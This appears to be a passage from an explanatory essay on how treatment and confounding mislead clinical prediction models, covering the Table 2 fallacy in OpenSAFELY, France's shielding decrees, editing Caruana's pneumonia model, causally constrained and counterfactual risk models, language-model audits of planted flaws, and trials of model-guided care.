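Medical papers often describe the participants in their first table and report the results of an adjusted model in their second. The **Table 2 fallacy** is to read every coefficient in such a model as that variable's causal effect. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the error in 2013. Their example, which the blogger ktwiener works through in *Table 2 fallacy*, was a model of HIV's effect on stroke that also included smoking and age. A researcher might include age to get a fair estimate for HIV, but age can affect stroke partly through smoking, and the coefficient for age leaves that part out because smoking is in the model.

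The regression formula encourages the mistake because, as DAGitty's lecture notes *The Table 2 Fallacy* point out, it treats the exposure like any other input. In the English study, a researcher estimating the effect of lung disease should adjust for smoking, because smoking causes lung disease and may affect death in other ways. But a researcher estimating the whole effect of smoking should leave lung disease out, so one model cannot estimate both effects.

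Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) made this criticism in *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, a letter written less than three weeks after the study appeared as a preprint on 7 May. The preprint had described "a slight protective effect" in current smokers, and people on Twitter were already repeating the claim that smoking protects. The three epidemiologists argued that each exposure needs its own analysis with its own confounders. They also doubted that the table was useful even for prediction, because a single hazard ratio from a large model means little alone and the OpenSAFELY researchers had not built a usable risk calculator. They asked the researchers to improve or remove the table and the matching chart.

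They revised the letter on 31 July to address the version in *Nature* and submitted it there. It appeared in *Epidemiology* in January 2021 as *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, alongside a critical letter by Peter Tennant and Eleanor Murray.

The OpenSAFELY researchers replied to both letters in *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*. They agreed that nobody should read the figures as causal effects, and said they had made this clear in the paper after comments on the preprint. They had also stopped using the ambiguous term "risk factors". They wrote that their aim was to describe who was dying of a new disease, not to estimate causal effects or make predictions. Such a description helps researchers decide which data to collect, how large later studies must be and which causes to investigate. It can also show that a proposed causal diagram conflicts with the data.

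This is a good defence of publishing the study within weeks, but a weaker defence of the fully adjusted column. The table did print the age-and-sex figures beside the fully adjusted ones, so a reader could see the smoking result change direction. The age-and-sex figure, 1.14, describes how much more often smokers die than other people of their age and sex. The fully adjusted figure, 0.89, compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same record of lung disease, heart disease, diabetes and so on, and it's hard to say what that describes. A later OpenSAFELY study, *Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes*, adjusted for age and sex only.

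Williamson and colleagues warned against interpreting their smoking result causally, but they concluded from the same model that existing disease explained only a small part of the higher death rates in ethnic minorities and deprived areas. This conclusion treats existing disease as a mediator, so it needs the causal assumptions they said they had not made. In their reply, they called such statements informed conjecture, which they thought was appropriate in a discussion section when policy was urgent.

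### What France did with the study

French documents confirm that the government used the study, but they do not support the report by van Geloven and colleagues that France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

The dispute was over a scheme that let vulnerable employees of private companies stay off work and receive an allowance. A court filing by a group of patients' associations, Renaloo's *Référé-suspension* (2020), reprints the three decrees that defined who was vulnerable. The decree of 5 May listed 11 situations, including chronic respiratory disease, obesity and being 65 or older. The decree of 29 August cut the list to four. The decree of 10 November restored the original 11 and added a group of neurological and rare diseases. None of the lists includes smoking. The first decree predates the OpenSAFELY preprint by two days, so the study can't be the reason it omitted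 smokers.

France's public health council also reported worse outcomes among infected smokers that spring. Its *Avis relatif au lien entre le tabagisme et la Covid 19* (HCSP, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 3,027 infected people in China, in which smokers had 2.51 times the odds of severe illness or death.

The main evidence that the government used the study is a court order, the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 15 octobre 2020*, which does not mention smokers. A national obesity association and several individuals had challenged the August decree. The health minister defended the shorter list with a chart of hazard ratios from an English study, published in *Nature* on 8 July, and with a French study of diabetes. The judge found that neither explained the choices, such as counting obesity only in people aged 65 or over who also had diabetes. He suspended the new criteria, and the court's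 press release confirmed that the May list applied again.

Someone on the side challenging the decree tweeted that the government's use of the study was the "BIGGEST TABLE 2 FALLACY EVER", and that the government had admitted using the table to withdraw protection from hundreds of thousands of workers. A later tweet announced the court's ruling and thanked epidemiologists on Twitter. The writer was probably Olivier Berruyer, an actuary and one of the claimants, because Wikipedia's article *Table 2 fallacy* cites one of his tweets as a source for the French episode. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2021) reproduce both tweets in *Choice of Outcome in COVID-19 Studies and Implications for Policy*. They list people with hypertension, chronic respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease among those who lost protection, but do not mention smokers in that group.

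Van Geloven and colleagues cite the published letter by Westreich and colleagues and Tennant's slides for their version. The letter's drafts date from May and July 2020, before the August decree, and the text of the slides discusses smoking but not France. Their version may have merged two true facts, that smoking is the best-known example of the fallacy in this table and that France used the table. Officials could have discussed smokers in private, but the claim that France nearly excluded them is poorly supported.

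The shorter list was in force for six weeks, so the documented episode was more serious than a near miss. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Chômage partiel et Covid-19* reports that a society of lung specialists had objected on behalf of people with chronic respiratory failure. The health minister, Olivier Véran, said he had wanted to keep vulnerable people from losing their place in working life.

Full adjustment made some of the excluded groups look safer than they were. Among people under 70, those with poorly controlled diabetes died of COVID-19 at 5.37 times the rate of people without diabetes of the same age and sex, but the fully adjusted ratio was 2.94. For cancer diagnosed in the past year, which roughly matches a group that kept its protection, the two ratios were 4.62 and 3.83. Diabetes therefore ranks above recent cancer after adjustment for age and sex alone, but below it after full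 adjustment. A government deciding whom to protect needs the ratio adjusted only for age and sex, because it includes the risk from any heart or kidney disease that has come with a worker's diabetes.

Westreich, Edwards and colleagues also object that deaths in the whole population depend partly on who catches the virus, which even a perfectly adjusted table would not account for. In their invented example, people with chronic respiratory disease are careful and catch the virus half as often as others, but are four times as likely to die if infected. Their death rate from the virus is therefore twice that of others. If they return to work and catch the virus as often as everyone else, it will rise to four times that of others.

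The English data contain a hint of this. When Williamson and colleagues counted only deaths up to 6 April, before distancing could have had much effect on them, the hazard ratio for chronic respiratory disease was 1.86 instead of 1.63, and for the most severe obesity it was 2.70 instead of 1.92. They suggest that people at high risk later followed the advice to stay at home more closely than others did. The lower figures would then describe the risk to people who were already protecting themselves. This is much like the problem with asthma in the pneumonia model.

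## Finding and correcting misleading associations in a model

Caruana deals with patterns like the asthma rule by building models that people can read and correct. His argument assumes that experts can see what a model does with each variable, recognise an effect that is wrong for the model's purpose, and change it without damaging the rest of the model.

The argument would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says that there is no longer a trade-off between readability and accuracy for data arranged in rows and columns. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) fitted four kinds of model to the records of 11,749 people in an international stroke trial and tested them on people who joined the trial later. The results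 support Caruana's claim, as the AUCs all lay between 0.789 and 0.794 and the neural networks scored lowest.

### Choosing a new number for asthma

In the 2015 pneumonia model, each variable adds a score to a baseline, and the total converts to a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the baseline is −2.2 and a patient with asthma scores zero on everything else.

| Asthma term | Total | Predicted risk of death |
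|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| 0, after deleting the term | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.5, after redrawing it | −1.7 | 15.4% |

These terms are invented. In the real records, patients with asthma had about 20% lower odds of death, which corresponds to a term of about −0.22 and a risk of 8.2%.

Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because they centre every curve to have an average score of zero across the training patients, an editor can delete one without shifting the average total score. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, deletes the asthma term and calls this a conservative edit, because asthma should arguably raise the risk.

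Deleting the asthma term amounts to claiming that patients with asthma have the same risk as otherwise similar patients without it. This choice can affect where someone is treated. For example, suppose a hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%, and a younger patient with asthma has other scores that add up to −0.6. With the asthma term at zero, the model predicts a risk of 5.7% and the patient goes home. With the term at +0.5, the predicted risk is 9.1% and the hospital admits the patient.

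The records can't show which number is right. In the earlier invented example, where 90% of patients with asthma got intensive care, the odds ratio for asthma was 1.83 (a term of +0.60) among patients in ordinary care and 1.21 (+0.19) among those in intensive care. The right number therefore depends on the care the patient will get, but the Pittsburgh data had no information about treatment and included nobody treated at home. An expert who enters +0.5 is guessing, although the guess may well be safer than the learned value.

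Testing the edited model on more patients from the same hospitals would not help either. Those patients received the same care, so the learned term of −0.5 would fit them best and every edit would make the model look worse. The edited model really would be worse for an insurer, so an expert can't call a curve wrong without knowing who will use the model and for what. The edit also does not change the baseline, which describes the risk of death in hospital for everyone.

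### What experts can miss

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to read them all. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model with 4,456 terms to data from 195,901 patients to predict hospital readmission within 30 days. To make it readable, they ranked the terms for one patient at a time and printed the six that raised the patient's predicted risk most. This helps a doctor understand why a patient has a high score. But a term like asthma lowers the predicted risk, so it would be at the other end of the ranking, where few people would look.

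Experts are also less likely to question an effect in the expected direction. If only 30% of patients with asthma had gone to intensive care in the invented example, 15.8% of them would have died, compared with 11.3% of other patients. A doctor would see that asthma raises the risk, as expected, and would not investigate further. But in ordinary care, 20% of patients with asthma would have died. The same could happen with heart failure or cancer if hospitals treat those patients more intensively, but not intensively enough to reverse the association.

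It is easy to think of a reason for an effect that looks odd. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues guess that retirement may change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care, that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, and that the fall after 100 is probably an artefact of having few patients but might reflect a rare group with genes for long life. Another expert could have given equally plausible reasons for jumps at different ages. Statistical tests for thresholds can show that a jump is unlikely to be due to chance, but not what caused it. The 2022 editing tool smooths the curve between 81 and 87, and its developers note that only causal experiments and analysis could identify the true effect of age.

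Caruana partly addresses these problems in his slides. He recommends that data scientists and medical experts investigate anomalies together, compare the curves with those from other years or hospitals, and consider cleaning the data or collecting more instead of editing the model. Any error that experts miss in a readable model would also be hard to find in an opaque one. That is a good reason to prefer readable models, but a hospital could still trust a model too much because experts had reviewed it.

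### Inspection and trials

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanations can't reliably show whether to trust a prediction for a particular patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve safety. They mainly criticize software that explains an opaque model after it has been built. Cynthia Rudin also distrusts such explanations, but in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* she argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models people can understand from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

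Inspecting a model is most useful before a trial, when it can reveal which patients need protection or separate analysis. Validation on past patients is not enough, because the asthma rule would have passed it. A trial would be a much better test, and hospitals could accept models on that basis, just as doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. But a trial of a model that nobody had inspected might have sent people with asthma home. If there were few of them, their deaths might not have changed the overall result.

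### Removing variables or patients

The simplest repair is to remove asthma and refit the model, but part of the misleading association can remain through wheezing, which is also among the 46 variables. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 patients with asthma wheeze, as do 10% of 9,000 other patients. Suppose also that 6.3% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others die, whether or not they wheeze. A model that includes wheezing but not asthma then predicts a risk of death of 8.3% for patients who wheeze and 9.9% for the rest. Wheezing lowers the predicted risk only because it is more common among patients with asthma. The prediction is too low for the 900 patients who wheeze but don't have asthma, since 10% of them die even with hospital care.

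For this reason, Caruana advises keeping suspect variables while fitting ("Let model become as biased as it can be") and editing their terms afterwards. In this example, the asthma term captures the whole pattern, so after deleting it the model predicts 10% for everyone. In real records, asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease overlap, and the fitting may divide one pattern among all three. Deleting the asthma term then leaves the parts captured by the other two terms.

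Adding a variable can also be misleading. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added a variable closely correlated with asthma and refitted the model, asthma by itself would probably appear to raise the risk. If the apparent benefit had merely shifted to the new variable, a patient with both characteristics would get much the same prediction as before, even though an expert might find the change reassuring.

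Developers could also exclude everyone with asthma from the training data. The model would then contain no asthma pattern, but it would also have no information about these patients. A doctor who used it for them anyway would be assessing them as people without asthma, much as if someone had set the asthma term to zero. Caruana and colleagues mention a third option, which is to record every patient with asthma as having died. The model would then recommend admitting all of them, but its predicted risks for them would be meaningless.

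### Forcing a curve to rise

If there is medical reason to expect risk to rise with a variable, developers can require the curve never to fall. Caruana uses this constraint to remove the dip after age 100. A procedure called pool adjacent violators can impose it after the model is fitted. Wherever one value is higher than the next, the procedure replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

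The result can look right and still be dangerous. In the earlier invented blood-test example, doctors treated everyone with a reading of 5 or more, and treatment halved the risk of death.

| Reading | Death rate in the records | After forcing the curve to rise | Death rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Just under 5 | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | 15% | 21% | 30% |
| 7 | 18% | 21% | 36% |

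With equal numbers of patients at each reading, the procedure flattens the top of the curve at 21%. This removes the odd drop at 5, which might have warned an expert, but the estimate for the sickest patients is still far below their risk without treatment. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the same rule usually sets the effect to zero.

### Limits taken from published studies

Developers can also use outside evidence to limit the size of an effect. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-step method to do this for models of cardiovascular death and lung cancer. The study used two American cohorts. The first was 53,452 people with a history of heavy smoking who had joined a lung-screening trial at 33 hospitals. The second was 6,814 adults from four ethnic groups who had no cardiovascular disease at the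 start of the long-running MESA study.

1. They draw a causal diagram and remove events that happened after the baseline scan, along with indices calculated from other variables in the model.
2. Before looking at any outcomes, they collect published hazard and odds ratios. Each variable then gets a permitted range, a fixed value, a required direction or no limit at all. If the published study doesn't match the cohort, for example because it adjusted for too much, they keep only the direction.
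3. They convert each published effect to the cohort's units by multiplying its logarithm by the variable's standard deviation and dividing by the published increment. If the odds ratio for 10 mmHg of blood pressure lay between 1.1 and 1.3, and the standard deviation were 20 mmHg, the weight would have to lie between 0.19 and 0.52.
4. They fit the weights to the outcomes within these limits. If a variable has only a required direction and the data favour the opposite one, its weight becomes zero.

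Lai and colleagues then changed one risk factor at a time in people's records and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Models without the constraints often gave the wrong answer.

| Simulated improvement | Results without constraints |
|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol 1 mmol/L lower (MESA) | In 20 of 24 model versions the effect was reversed, and predicted risk rose for 46% to 100% of people |
| Systolic blood pressure 10 mmHg lower (MESA) | Predicted risk rose for 31% to 53% of people in four models |
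| Body mass index 5 points lower (screening trial, fitted to one hospital) | Predicted risk rose for about half of people |
| Body mass index 5 points lower (screening trial, fitted to 32 hospitals) | In 4 of 8 models the effect was reversed, and predicted risk rose for 55% to 62% of people |

Treatment and illness can both reverse the apparent effect of cholesterol. Doctors give statins, which lower cholesterol, to people at high risk, and many chronic diseases lower cholesterol while raising the risk of death.

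Accuracy did not reveal these errors. When the researchers fitted models to data from 32 hospitals and tested them on the remaining one, the constrained model's AUC was 0.726 and the unconstrained models' AUCs were between 0.725 and 0.730. The constraints improved accuracy only when data were scarce. In models fitted to data from a single hospital, the constraints raised the average AUC at the other 32 from 0.656 to 0.725.

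With the full constraints, nobody's predicted risk rose when a risk factor improved. This is weak evidence for the method, because a weighted sum can't rise when a factor with a positive weight falls. The constrained model also predicted that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would multiply the risk of cardiovascular death by 0.865, close to the 0.86 found in randomised trials for deaths from vascular disease. That agreement is more informative, but it largely reflects the published figures that the researchers put into the model, so it doesn't show that the method can discover an unmeasured effect.

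The MESA results also show the weakness of fixing only the direction. When the researchers did this, the weights of six established risk factors, including total cholesterol, fell to zero in 63% to 85% of fits, whereas using the published ranges kept them positive.

Most of the published effects came from observational studies, so the constraints can introduce those studies' confounding into the model. In the main cardiovascular model for the screening trial, the three published ranges came from studies of high blood pressure, alcohol and emphysema. The effects of moderate drinking are known to be hard to separate from those of drinkers' health and income. For pneumonia, a developer searching the literature could find Zein and Erzurum's odds ratio of 0.41 for asthma. Using it as a limit would force the model to keep the misleading association. Lai and colleagues preregistered their main tests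 in the screening trial, but not those in MESA. No hospital has yet used the model to make decisions about patients.

### Language models as auditors

Language models could do some of the work of reading curves and looking for odd effects. Liu and Yang describe a 2023 project, TalkToEBM, in which a language model was used to read the curves of an additive model, flag surprising effects and suggest repairs. The project did not include a test of whether these effects held in new patients.

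Liu and Yang ran a stricter test with their stroke models. They made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted error: a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in predicted risk with no medical basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited these copies and the eight original models three times each. It could enter data for invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see inside the models and was not told which ones had flaws.

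The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest reversal, which affected a factor with an average effect of 0.29. The asthma term in the old pneumonia records, at about −0.22, is even smaller in magnitude. A program that the researchers wrote to find the flaws found all 24, but they knew what kinds of error to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so the test doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind.

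False alarms were common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed a predefined test. Most of these described something real but small, but 164 could not be found in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the original models. A hospital would need a program to check each report before an expert reviewed it.

The language model also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the original models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Those that held may still be unsafe to act on, since the asthma association would probably have held too.

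Other tests give language models a more direct role in the analysis. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) measured how often six language models built a risk model for the right target. With no hint, one language model succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, while the other five succeeded 0 to 4 times each. Given some context, three of the six succeeded at least 28 times, and given the procedure, all six succeeded every time. But two of the three that did well with context stated the assumptions behind their work in only 2 of 28 and 3 of 28 cases. A doctor reading the result would have trouble judging whether those assumptions were reasonable.

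Language models do fairly well on abstract puzzles about colliders. For example, if a skier in hospital has a broken leg, cancer becomes a less likely reason for the stay. People tend to adjust their beliefs too little in such cases. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most language models adjusted more strongly than people did and avoided the typical human errors. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) sets harder tasks, using small datasets with Simpson's or Berkson's paradox built in. On the Simpson's paradox tasks, it gives no credit for an answer based only on the overall association. Each of these datasets has only three variables, though. In hospital records, the collider may be one of thousands of variables, or it may be the reason the patients are in the records.

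Language models can also introduce misleading associations. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), models that read clinical notes wrongly inferred drug use when a note mentioned alcohol or smoking. A model adapted for medicine made the same mistake, and adding warnings and extra examples to the instructions only partly fixed it. If a hospital used such a model to fill in its records, the false entries would strengthen the association between smoking and drug use in the data, and prediction models later trained on those records would learn it.

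None of these tests measured whether language models tell people that asthma or smoking is protective. The closest evidence comes from *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), which gave 22 language models abstracts of medical papers, some of them worded to make a treatment sound better than its results justified. The models overestimated the benefit from the slanted abstracts, and their plain-language summaries repeated the slant. A model's summary of an early paper on smoking and COVID-19 could likewise repeat the paper's causal claim and leave out the table or footnote that might have made a careful reader doubt it.

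## Predicting what happens when treatment changes

An expert who edits a model has to guess how patients would do under different care. Measuring the model's accuracy can't check that guess, because the test data only include outcomes under the care that past patients received.

Testing models on observed outcomes can even favour the wrong one. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, simulated patients, about half of whom received a treatment, and built two models to predict how patients would fare without it. One model ignored the treatment and the other corrected for it. On the observed outcomes, the model that ignored treatment had a smaller average squared error than the other (2.9 against 5.5). When nobody received the treatment, its error was larger (3.6 against 1.0).

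### Three ways of handling treatment

Developers usually include treatment as an input, restrict the data to only treated or only untreated patients, or ignore treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) argue that none of these approaches reliably estimates the risk under a given treatment. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a clinic has ten years of records for 1,000 men who were 60 at the start. Each man either started statins at once and kept taking them, or never took them. The doctors decided who got statins by looking only at cholesterol.

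| Cholesterol | Heart attacks and strokes with statins | Heart attacks and strokes without statins |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45 of 300 men (15%) | 20 of 100 men (20%) |
| Normal | 3 of 100 men (3%) | 20 of 500 men (4%) |

Statins cut the risk by a quarter in both groups. The clinic wants a calculator that uses only age and sex and recommends statins if a man's risk without them is at least 10%. If none of the 1,000 men had taken statins, 20% of the 400 with high cholesterol and 4% of the other 600 would have had a heart attack or stroke. That is 104 men, so the calculator should give 10.4% as the risk without statins.

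A model with statins as an input predicts a risk of 12% for men who take them (48 of 400) and 6.7% for men who don't (40 of 600). Statins appear harmful, as blood pressure medication did in PREDICT. Restricting the data to men who never took statins gives 6.7% again, because most of these men had normal cholesterol. Ignoring statins gives 8.8% (88 of 1,000), which is the risk under current care. All three approaches predict a risk below 10% for a man not taking statins, so the calculator would wrongly advise against them.

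Adding cholesterol to the calculator would fix the first two methods in this example, because nothing else influenced the doctors. Real doctors also respond to things that nobody recorded. Some people suggested using the EuroSCORE model, which predicts death after heart surgery, to decide whether to operate. But its developers had data only on patients who had surgery, so it has the same weakness as the models built only from ECMO patients.

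### How much QRISK3 underestimates

QRISK3 is an example of the third method, because its developers ignored whether people later started statins. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle fitted it to the records of 7.89 million people in England and tested it on another 2.67 million (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, 2017). They did not use cholesterol readings taken after a statin prescription, because statins lower cholesterol, but they did not correct for the drugs' effect on heart attacks and strokes.

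The model did well in the test, with a C statistic (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men, and its predictions matched the observed rates. But the test practices came from the same health system and years as those used to build the model, so their patients would have started statins about as often. The test therefore could not show whether the model underestimated the risk without statins.

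The underestimate seems to be small. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, built similar models from the records of 1.68 million people in England, 14% of whom started statins during the study. They estimated what the risk would have been without statins, using the reduction of about 25% found in randomised trials. This raised the average ten-year risk for 65-year-old men from 17.3% to 18.5%. Few people crossed the 10% threshold at which English guidelines recommend statins, partly because every man over 69 and every woman over 76 was above it in both models.

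Xu and colleagues assumed the same 25% benefit for everyone, and they tested the corrected predictions against survival times adjusted with the same figure. The test therefore can't show that 25% was right for these patients. They corrected only for statins, although people at high risk often start blood pressure drugs as well.

Ignoring treatment matters more when the treatment is more powerful. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) studied 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, the risk of dying within ten years was 43% under the transplant policy of the time. Without transplants, it would have been an estimated 59% to 62%. A doctor who read the first figure as the risk on dialysis alone would greatly underestimate that risk.

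### Estimating the risk under a stated treatment

Developers first have to define the risk they want. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) list what they should specify, which for statins could look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults without heart disease or stroke who could reasonably take statins or go without |
| Time of prediction | The appointment at which they decide |
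| Outcome and period | Heart attack or stroke within ten years |
| Inputs | Facts available before the decision, such as age and blood pressure |
| Treatment | No statins for ten years, or statins from now on |

The inputs to the finished model can differ from the variables that developers need to correct for confounding. Boyer and colleagues use X for everything recorded about a patient before treatment and X* for the part of it that the finished model will use. If A is the treatment and Y is the outcome, the risk under treatment a is

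risk under a = E[ E[Y | X, A = a] | X* ]

The inner part is the risk among patients who received treatment a, calculated separately for each kind of patient. The outer part averages these risks over all patients with the same X*, whatever treatment they received. In the invented clinic, X* is age and sex, and X also includes cholesterol:

Without statins: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4%

With statins: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3% = 7.8%

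Weighting gives the same result. Only a quarter of the men with high cholesterol went without statins, so each of these untreated men counts as four. Each untreated man with normal cholesterol counts as 1.2. The 20 heart attacks and strokes among untreated men with high cholesterol then count as 80, and the 20 among untreated men with normal cholesterol count as 24, for a total of 104 in 1,000 men.

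The result is correct only under three assumptions.

- **No unmeasured confounding.** X must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the clinic had not recorded cholesterol, the formula would have given 6.7%, and nothing in the records would have revealed the error.
- **Comparable patients under each option.** Some patients of every kind must have received each treatment.
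- **A well-defined treatment.** "Statins" has to mean the same thing in the records as in the prediction. It doesn't if the records show prescriptions but many patients never took the pills, or if the doses have since changed.

Real patients often start a drug years later, after a bad test result. Developers then need repeated measurements to estimate at each point how likely a person was to start. Boyer and colleagues did this with data from the MESA study. They selected 4,149 people who were eligible for statins and had never taken them, stopped following each person once they started one, and gave more weight to similar people who had not. An ordinary model of the same data generally underestimated the risk without statins. The weighted model had a slightly smaller estimated error for a population without statins (0.087 against 0.090), but the difference is small compared with its uncertainty.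 For simplicity, Boyer and colleagues also dropped people who were lost to follow-up or died of other causes first, so inclusion depended on what happened to people later.

A model that subtracts a fixed benefit for a drug could count part of that benefit twice when patients have repeated appointments. A blood pressure drug, for example, works by lowering blood pressure, which is also an input to the model, so the reading at the next visit already reflects some of the benefit. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that such a model gave inconsistent risks over time in the records of 4 million people in the UK. A model based on what the blood pressure would have been without the drug solved the problem and ranked patients just as well. The method assumes that the developers already know the causal structure.

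### When similar patients all get the same treatment

Suppose the clinic had given statins to all 400 men with high cholesterol. The records would then contain no men with high cholesterol who went without statins. Their risk without statins could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 1,000 men could be anything from 2.4% to 42.4%. A statistical model would still produce a single figure by assuming that statins work for these men as they do for men with normal cholesterol.

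The estimate is also fragile if *nearly* all of them got statins. If only four men with high cholesterol didn't, each one represents 100 men in the estimate. One more or one fewer heart attack among the four would change the clinic's estimate by 10 percentage points. More records from the same clinic would improve the estimate slowly, and not at all if its doctors gave statins to every man with high cholesterol.

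Outside evidence can help estimate the risk without treatment. The men with high cholesterol had a 15% risk on statins, and if trials show that statins cut the risk by a quarter, their risk without them is 15% / 0.75, or 20%. Xu and colleagues' method uses this reasoning. The reasoning is harder to apply to the pneumonia records, because every patient was in hospital and no trial has measured how much hospital care helps people with asthma and pneumonia.

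### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Researchers often recommend rechecking a model's accuracy once doctors are using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can pass this check even when using it makes patients' outcomes worse.

They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With some invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind:

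| | Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Using the model has led to 20 deaths within six months, and the model now appears better at ranking patients. Doctors acted on its prediction that these patients would die early, which made the prediction more accurate.

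The proof covers a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They reach three main results.

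1. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as a life-saving treatment does when the outcome is survival, the model is always self-fulfilling.
2. The model is harmful if doctors withdraw a treatment from a group that it helps, or start giving it to a group that it harms. The model's accuracy on past patients has no bearing on this.
3. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment has changed or the change made no difference to the outcome.

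Together, the first two results mean that withdrawing a helpful treatment from patients with a poor predicted survival is always both harmful and self-fulfilling in this situation. Doctors do use scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't show that using the Manchester score has harmed anyone, and their definition of harm leaves out the side effects that patients avoid by going untreated.

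The third result means that checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a model also becomes miscalibrated when its use helps patients. Suppose that 20 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients used to have heart attacks, and that doctors now use the model to give the high-risk group a drug that reduces its heart attacks to 12. The model's predictions for this group are now too high and its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.53, so a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it.

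In this simple situation, a change in AUC can be interpreted only by someone who knows what doctors did before.

| Before the model | With the model | What a rise in AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients | Harm |

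A fall in AUC means the opposite in each row. The pneumonia model would have belonged in the third row, because all the patients were in hospital and the plan was to keep only high-risk patients there. If patients with asthma had died at home, the model's accuracy would have fallen, so monitoring might have caught the problem, but only after some deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging past deployments. They do not cover models with many inputs or hospitals where treatment already varied, which they leave to future work.

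### Trials of model-guided care

The best test of a model is whether patients do better when doctors use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors or hospitals to use the model or not. Randomising individual patients works less well, because doctors may apply what they learn from the model to patients in the group treated without it.

Researchers have run such a trial for the decision that interested the Pittsburgh team, which was whom to admit to hospital. The trial tested a protocol that advised doctors using the Pneumonia Severity Index, a points score that Fine and colleagues published in 1997. They derived the score from 14,199 hospital patients, apparently the same ones whose records the Pittsburgh team used, and it does not include asthma. In *A controlled trial of a critical pathway for treatment of community-acquired pneumonia*,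 Marrie and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned nine Canadian hospitals to the protocol and ten to their usual practice, with 1,743 patients in total. Hospitals with the protocol admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% in the other hospitals, and used 1.7 fewer bed days per patient. Deaths, complications, readmissions and quality of life did not differ significantly between the two groups.

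This is good evidence that the whole protocol reduced the use of hospital beds without obvious harm. It is weaker evidence about the score, because the protocol also specified an antibiotic and included rules for care in hospital. Deaths are rare among low-risk patients, so a trial of this size could have missed a small increase in deaths.

A Spanish trial by Carratalà and colleagues (2005) tested the assumption that patients with a low risk in hospital would also do well at home. It randomly assigned 224 patients with fairly low scores to treatment at home or in hospital. Treatment succeeded in 83.6% of those at home and 80.7% of those in hospital. Cooper and colleagues' ethical objection to such a trial was about severely ill people, and researchers could use the score to exclude them.

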